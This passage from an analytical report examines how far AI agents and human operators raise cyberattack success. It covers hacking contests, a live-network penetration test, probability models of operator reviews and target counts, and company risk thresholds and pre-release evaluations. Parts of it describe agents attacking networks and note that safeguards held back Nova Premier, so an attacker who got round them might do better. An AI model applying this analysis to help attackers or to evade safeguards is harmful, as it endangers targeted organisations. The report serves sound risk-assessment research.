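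An attacker could work the same way by letting the agent run alone and stepping in only when it gets stuck. This avoids most of the harm a bad operator can do, as long as the agent's failed attempt hasn't alerted the victim.

CSAW's main contest in 2025 gave teams ten days for 16 challenges and let them choose how to use AI. In "human-in-the-loop" entries, people talked to a model and ran the tools themselves. Autonomous entries were agents that got no help during a run, and hybrid entries combined the two.

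| Type of entry | Teams | Average number solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The published counts for individual challenges put the human-in-the-loop teams' average at 3.2 rather than 2.7, but the ranking is the same. Hybrid teams also solved 44% of the reverse-engineering challenges, while human-in-the-loop teams solved 12% and autonomous teams solved none.

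This order is consistent with chat users holding a model back and skilled operators improving an agent, but the autonomous and hybrid groups had only five teams between them, and Xi and colleagues warn that more experienced teams probably chose more automation. The scoring rules encouraged that choice by offering bonus credit for autonomous work. The best human-in-the-loop team solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team, so using a chat window didn't hold every team back. The averages also leave out the 16 of 38 teams that didn't submit a valid solution.

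Xi and colleagues ran separate contests for beginners and experts, but the conditions differed too much for the results to show how much background matters. The 29 beginners had five weeks, lessons and five easy challenges that ChatGPT was known to solve, while the five experts had three months and 50 challenges. All 18 beginner teams built an agent and submitted valid work, and nearly all used a simple design in which one agent did everything.

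The judges disqualified an autonomous entry because a person had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit. That was the right decision in a contest between autonomous agents, but the operator of a real intrusion can give an agent this kind of help.

A novice can sometimes help too. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a student with no hacking experience who supervised an open-source agent on five challenges from an Austrian national contest. The student solved four. On one of these, the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly, so the student did a calculation by hand and finished after seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours for earlier entrants who answered a survey. The student gave up on the fifth challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts, while an expert in the survey reported solving it in an hour on the first attempt.

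The student was one of the two researchers and had worked with computer systems for about six years, so this is a single case of a technically experienced novice. Most of the 29 people in the survey had also used AI in their work, so the survey doesn't provide a value for H.

### AI-assisted teams against human-only teams

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents and 958 were human-only. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, about 73% of these AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

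Those percentages don't measure how many challenges each team solved. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%. If teams that solved none are counted as zero, the averages fall to about 20% and 7%, so the AI teams solved roughly 2.7 times as many.

Hack The Box advertises a larger figure of 3.2. It divides the AI teams' success rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge and then averages these ratios, which gives heavy weight to challenges that very few teams solved. If half of each group solved one challenge, and 5% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solved another, the ratios would be 1 and 5, with an average of 3. Yet 100 AI teams would have produced only 55 solutions, compared with 51 from 100 human-only teams.

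The same method gives these ratios for different groups and levels of difficulty:

| Comparison | AI teams' success rate divided by human-only teams' |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% of each group | 2.84 |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.69 |
| Very easy challenges | 2.40 |
| Medium challenges | 3.89 |
| Hard challenges | 2.97 |

The advantage was smaller among the best teams, in line with the chatbot trials, and was largest on medium challenges. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, and there were three that no AI team solved. The best human-only team solved all 36. This suggests that the best unaided people still beat the best people with AI, but the evidence is weak because there were eight times as many human-only teams, so one of them was more likely to be exceptional.

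The "AI" teams also had people overseeing their agents. NeuroGrid therefore compares C with H, and its results can't show what the agents would have done alone. Hack The Box doesn't report how often the people stepped in. Some may have intervened very little, because the agent that nearly won the campus contest without help came from one of NeuroGrid's top teams.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that the lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box links this to limited oversight of the agents and a lack of skill with the tools.

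Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a few very slow AI teams raised the average time, since Hack The Box used medians.

Self-selection is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Anyone who can connect an agent to a contest platform probably knows more about computers than the average entrant. The human-only group may also have contained many casual visitors, since 517 of its 958 teams solved nothing. Hack The Box also does not describe any check that these teams worked without AI. If some of them used chatbots, AI's true advantage was larger than the measured one.

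Hack The Box sells training for people and AI agents, and its report urges companies to invest in it. This may explain why the company put the most impressive ratios on the first page, but it is no reason to think the company invented the data.

### Professional testers on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real university network of about 8,000 computers because CTFs are artificial. Ten professional testers, paid $2,000 each, looked for weaknesses for up to ten hours. So did several agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, a harness that the Stanford-led team built. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises a changing group of sub-agents, and another component checks their findings before submitting them.

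Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The better version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models, came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a person with 111.4. The other version used only GPT-5 and scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex as the harness and 19.4 with a simpler harness. Claude Code refused the task.

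Both versions of ARTEMIS reported more false findings than most of the professionals did, despite the checking component. Each version submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid for the mixed version and 6 for the GPT-5 version. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a success code from the server for a successful login. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

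Graphical interfaces caused other failures. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system that they controlled through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it couldn't use the page properly. The professionals gave up on an old server that wouldn't load in modern browsers, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Somebody working with ARTEMIS might have found both flaws, but Lin and colleagues didn't test any such team, so their experiment measured H and S on a real network but not C.

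Lin and colleagues tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find four flaws that people had found and it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail, and it found every flaw at least once. They conclude that the agent had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it. For Incalmo's older models the main obstacle had been execution, so the most useful kind of human help may be changing as models improve. However, the hints came from people who already knew the flaws were there, and the agent got only one run at each level of detail.

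The abstract gives the cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants" as $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version beat half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing. These figures exclude the time people spent checking findings and watching the agents, which a member of the research team did throughout.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. A real attacker would have faced more resistance, although the approvals helped the professionals as much as they helped the agents.

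### When the person helped

People most likely lowered the result when they relayed information and commands between a capable model and the computer. Many of the campus competitors gave the model less information than it needed, then ran its commands without assessing them. An agent with the same model could gather the missing information itself. This probably explains a good part of the gap between the chat users and the best agents, although the contest can't separate the effects of prompting from those of the interface.

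People improved the results when they let an agent do most of the work and added something it lacked. In the campus contest they supplied a missing file and a better direction, and in the Austrian case a calculation. The evidence here is thinner, since it comes from two extra challenges, three hybrid teams and one student, but it agrees with the earlier experiments in which a person or a program kept an agent on course.

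To help an agent, an operator has to notice that it is stuck and know what to change. The slow AI teams in NeuroGrid show that having an operator present is not enough. Practice seems to help, and attackers get plenty of it. The OALABS intruder was low-skilled but had at least 14 victims. If each victim counted as a solved challenge, Tang and colleagues' scale would rate the intruder as an expert in using AI.

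### Points and victims

Students in a contest all get the same list of targets, and the hard ones are worth the most points. Many attackers can choose their own targets and skip the difficult ones. In the campus contest, the best agent solved 8 of the 9 easy challenges without help, but only 4 of the 8 medium and hard ones. An attacker who picks easy targets could therefore expect a success rate closer to 89% than to the agent's overall 71%, and would have little use for a skilled operator. Skilled help would be much more useful to an attacker who must break into one particular organisation and can't avoid the hard parts.

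Scoring systems also reward things that attackers don't care about. Lin and colleagues gave extra points for technically difficult findings, but a criminal would rather have a simple way in. All ten of their professionals, including the one who came last, found at least one flaw that gave them system or administrator access.

On the other hand, contests are easier than real networks in the same ways as other practice targets, such as having a guaranteed solution and no penalty for raising an alarm. These differences matter little to attackers who can move on to another company. For attackers with only one target, a contest score is likely to overstate their chances of success, even if they are better operators than most students.

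## Models that connect test scores to the risk of attacks

Whether a contest score overstates an attacker's chances depends partly on how many organisations the attacker can try and how often somebody catches the agent's mistakes. Several groups of researchers have tried to link test scores to actual harm, but they had to fill the largest gaps with expert guesses.

### Ten steps and five reviews

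If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole attack alone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose an operator reviews the work after every block of two steps. That makes five reviews, close to the four to six decision points Anthropic reported for GTG-1002. If a block has failed, the operator notices with probability q and has the agent retry it once. If the operator doesn't notice, the attack fails.

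The agent gets through a block on the first try with probability b = p². With the operator's help, the chance of getting through it is

b + (1 − b)qb.

The second term of the formula covers the case where the first try fails (1 − b), the operator notices (q) and the second try works (b). With p = 0.9 and an operator who notices every failure, each block succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.964. All five blocks succeed with probability 0.964⁵, or about 83%.

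| Success rate per step | Agent alone | Operator notices half of the failures | Operator notices every failure | Most that the operator can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 9% | 22% | 19 points |
| 0.90 | 35% | 55% | 83% | 48 points |
| 0.99 | 90% | 95% | 99.8% | 9 points |

The operator helps the agent in the middle row most. The weakest agent fails so often that one retry per block is rarely enough for the attack to succeed, and the strongest makes few errors for the operator to correct. This may partly explain why guidance helped some models a great deal in earlier experiments and others hardly at all.

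The same formula applies whether the agent or a human operator reviews the work. If an agent with p = 0.9 detects half of its own failures and retries, its solo score is 55%. A perfect operator could then add only 28 points, because the agent already corrects some of the failures that the operator would otherwise correct.

An operator can also reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose an operator notices every failure but also mistakenly gives up on 3% of the blocks that have gone well. For p = 0.9, the success rate falls from 83% to 71%, which is still twice the agent's rate alone. For p = 0.99, it falls from 99.8% to 86%, which is lower than the agent's rate alone. So as agents improve, an operator whose judgement stays the same can go from helping them to holding them back.

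All of these figures assume that a retry carries no risk. On a real network, each retry gives an active defender another chance to notice the intruder. If every attempt at a block carries a 5% risk that the defender removes the intruder, the success rate for p = 0.9 falls from 35% to 27% without an operator, and from 83% to 62% with a perfect operator.

### Thirty targets

If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into any one organisation and tries 30, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, assuming the results are independent. The table compares this with three other situations.

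| Situation | Chance of at least one victim | Average number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 independent targets at 5% each | 79% | 1.5 |
| 15 independent targets at 10% each | 79% | 1.5 |
| 30 targets with the same security product, which stops the attack half of the time | 48% | 1.5 |
| A ban after 10 of the 30 independent targets | 40% | 0.5 |

The 15 targets could belong to an operator who reviews the work more carefully, which doubles the success rate but leaves time for only half as many attacks. The average number of victims would be the same. A trial that measured success per target would show a large benefit from the extra care, but an attacker who doesn't mind who the victims are would gain nothing from it.

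Organisations often share defences because they buy the same products. In the third situation, the shared product either stops the attack everywhere or fails everywhere, and if it fails, each target has a 10% chance of becoming a victim. The average number of victims is still 1.5, but the attacker more often gets none and, when the product fails, tends to get several at once.

Detection at one target also affects the attacker's chances at the others. The first organisation to notice an attack can share the addresses and files involved so the others can block them. An AI company that bans the attacker's account stops all the remaining attacks at once, unless the attacker has another account, perhaps a stolen one, or can switch to a different model.

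### Why a capable model may not be a common weapon

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that success on a hacking test shouldn't be treated as direct evidence of risk, because a risk assessment also has to estimate how often attackers will use a capability and how much harm will follow. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

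Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. An independent group's count of phishing attacks fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email was probably never the main obstacle, though they accept that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the new tools.

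Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their approach to people who use a chatbot for help with individual hacking tasks. Three models from 2024 or earlier complied with at least 90% of 100 realistic requests and answered 33% to 55% of them correctly. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate because the attacker still needed technical knowledge and the chatbot only sped up existing methods.

This analysis concerns a person assisted by AI. The percentages are its only measurements, and the judgements about cost, skill and adoption are Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own. The same factors are more worrying for a supervised agent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that building an agent for hacking often took "immense skill" and that more attackers might adopt agents if this changed. By 2026 it had changed, because attackers could download ready-made frameworks.

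Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so it may be safer to test everything a model can do and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The two views are compatible if researchers use tests of agents working alone as the early warning, then do the slower work of studying adoption for the capabilities where scores are rising.

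### The cost of each stage

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, try to connect tests to the resources attackers need. They work at Google DeepMind and had access to Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these records and other data on incidents, they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and other malware, and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker.

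A bottleneck matters more than an easy stage because it takes up more of the attack's total time. Suppose an attack has one stage that takes 100 hours and two that take 10 hours each. An AI that halves the long stage saves 50 of the 120 hours. An AI that does one of the short stages perfectly saves only 10 hours, although it might score higher on a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises AI companies to identify the stages where an attack would need AI or benefit greatly from it.

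Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTFs that covered the bottlenecks. The model worked as an agent and could run at most 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that the AI of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, but did not give them breakthrough abilities.

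In this framework, a human attacker pays for each stage, but no human took part in the tests. The attacker's savings depend on how long they spend checking the agent's work, which the tests therefore don't show. Suppose that a task takes a person 10 hours, an agent succeeds at it 30% of the time, and the person does the task themselves when the agent fails. If checking the agent's attempt takes 1 hour, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 hours and saves 2. If checking takes 4 hours, the average is 11 hours, which is 1 hour longer than working without the agent.

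The costs of the stages came partly from records of real breaches and partly from experts' estimates of relative costs in historical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective. The estimates can also go out of date quickly. Gemini did best on tasks about avoiding detection and identification (40%) and worst on exploiting flaws (about 6%), whereas in Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra did better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection. The challenges were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that attackers may now need human help at different stages than they did in 2025.

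### Putting a figure on the harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to turn test scores into harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated the expected damage per year:

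number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities that the attacker manages each ATT&CK tactic the attack needs, given that they managed the previous one. This resembles the ten-step example, except that the steps don't have to be independent. The formula has no separate terms for reviews and retries. Experts give a single probability for all the times that an attack uses a tactic, and have to include the effect of any corrections by the operator in that number.

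Murray and colleagues first used data on past incidents to model a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then asked how each factor in the model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

The input is a solo agent's score (S), and the output includes the success rate of human attackers who use the agent (C). Experts have to guess how the two are related because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objectively verifiable data connect them. They write that controlled trials would be better where possible, but nobody can run a realistic trial with state hackers attacking espionage targets. Experts can also be asked to imagine models that don't exist yet, which trials can't test.

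Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. Even that model required 50 estimates from each expert per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

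When the human and simulated experts estimated values for the same model, their probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans weren't entirely reliable either. One gave a figure that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

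Even small errors can matter in a model of this kind. If ten factors are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times the correct value (1.1¹⁰). Murray and colleagues therefore call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. These decreases may not show that AI holds skilled attackers back, because Murray and colleagues attribute much of the drop to how the simulated experts answered. The simulated experts predicted that AI would create friction for such attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. No single factor drove the changes across all nine models. Even a perfect method for getting from S to C would therefore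 leave much of the risk unexplained, because AI can also change the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do.

Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the ratio C ÷ H. If AI raises an attacker's success rate from 1% to 3%, the efficacy uplift is 3, while the uplift measured as the difference C − H is 2 percentage points. The ratio matters more to a criminal with thousands of targets, but the difference matters more to a spy with only one.

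They also assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of and that defenders don't change their behaviour. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues defend them by pointing out that attackers still get round safeguards and probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. A chance of one half would halve the estimated risk.

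The three projects are not fully independent. Swanda is one of Murray's co-authors, and both he and Lukošiūtė advised on or reviewed SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray and colleagues also took their first list of attack types from Rodriguez and colleagues. All three groups consider test scores insufficient, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. The arithmetic of reviews and targets also supports their view.

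### Thresholds for attacks without a human

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one, but they don't usually calculate expected damage before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

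OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for hacking, and both describe an agent working alone. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

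In August 2026, OpenAI used internal evaluations and expert assessments to decide that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. Tests of an agent working alone are the right kind of evidence here. AISI's later test on the Zero Energy range fits the second description especially well because the agent received only an objective, although it attacked only one network, which was simulated.

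However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk from hacking partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model can give these people a great deal of help before it can attack alone. The agent with p = 0.9 fails about two out of three attacks alone, so testers might reasonably conclude that it still needs a human, but a good operator would succeed with it 83% of the time.

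In principle, the lower threshold could cover such a model. But when OpenAI warned that coming models might reach the High level, the test results it gave also came from CTFs. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This large increase doesn't show how much either model would help a person. The thresholds may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

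### Thresholds for help to people

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, describes the risk from hacking as models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". This includes both a chatbot that advises a beginner and an agent that carries out most of the attack. The natural way to gather evidence of this risk would be to compare what people can do with and without the model.

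Google relies mainly on what it calls early warning evaluations, together with expert assessments and other information. It tries to test the model with the harness and computing power that people are likely to use, which should bring the solo score closer to what an attacker could get. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers past incidents and what other public models can do. This evidence can reflect the effects of human operators that a solo test misses. Google accepts that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

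The April 2026 version added lower warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks, but not for hacking. A model that makes many ordinary attackers somewhat more effective might therefore stay below Google's only cyber threshold, even if the total harm is large.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and mentioned both enhancing and automating sophisticated attacks, so it covered help to people as well as attacks by agents alone. Anthropic also publishes evidence of both kinds. It tests Claude alone on CTFs and simulated networks, and it investigates how attackers have used Claude. The investigations are better evidence about operators, but Anthropic can only do them after somebody has misused a model.

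### Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier

A company can also have people try to misuse a model before its release. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that combined automated tests with work by human experts. Amazon had to decide whether the model crossed the company's threshold for offensive cyber operations, one of three risk areas it assesses before a release.

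The automated part consisted of 40 public CTFs and a set of questions about security. Nova Premier did better on the questions than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did not solve more of the CTFs. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model's greater knowledge of security had not made it better at carrying out attacks.

An operator might still benefit from that knowledge. In several CTFs, Nova Premier recognised the weakness and outlined the right approach but did not finish the attack. A skilled person could perhaps have finished it, in which case the unchanged CTF score would understate how useful the model had become. A novice would probably have got stuck where the model did.

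In the human part of the testing, Amazon's own security teams used the model to try to develop malware that security products would miss and to look for serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that the model's refusals and content filters held up well and that it met Amazon's safety requirements.

This exercise was closer to real misuse than a CTF, because experts could rephrase their requests and build on earlier answers. But Krishna and colleagues report no success rate for the experts and had no comparison group without the model, so the exercise can't be used to estimate C or H. They say that safety evaluations should make sure the model doesn't provide "material 'uplift'", but their cyber evaluation couldn't measure it. The result also may not apply to novices, who might have gained more from the model or failed to use it at all.

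The safeguards also make the automated results harder to interpret. In one CTF, the content filters stopped Nova Premier before it could produce the final attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training may also explain why it left other challenges unfinished. If so, the safeguards account for part of the low score, and an attacker who got round them could get better results from the model.

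METR raised the same problem when it reviewed the part of the evaluation on whether Nova Premier could do AI research by itself. It recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards switched off. Repeating the CTFs this way would have shown whether Nova Premier failed to finish the attacks because it lacked the ability or because the filters and safety training held it back.
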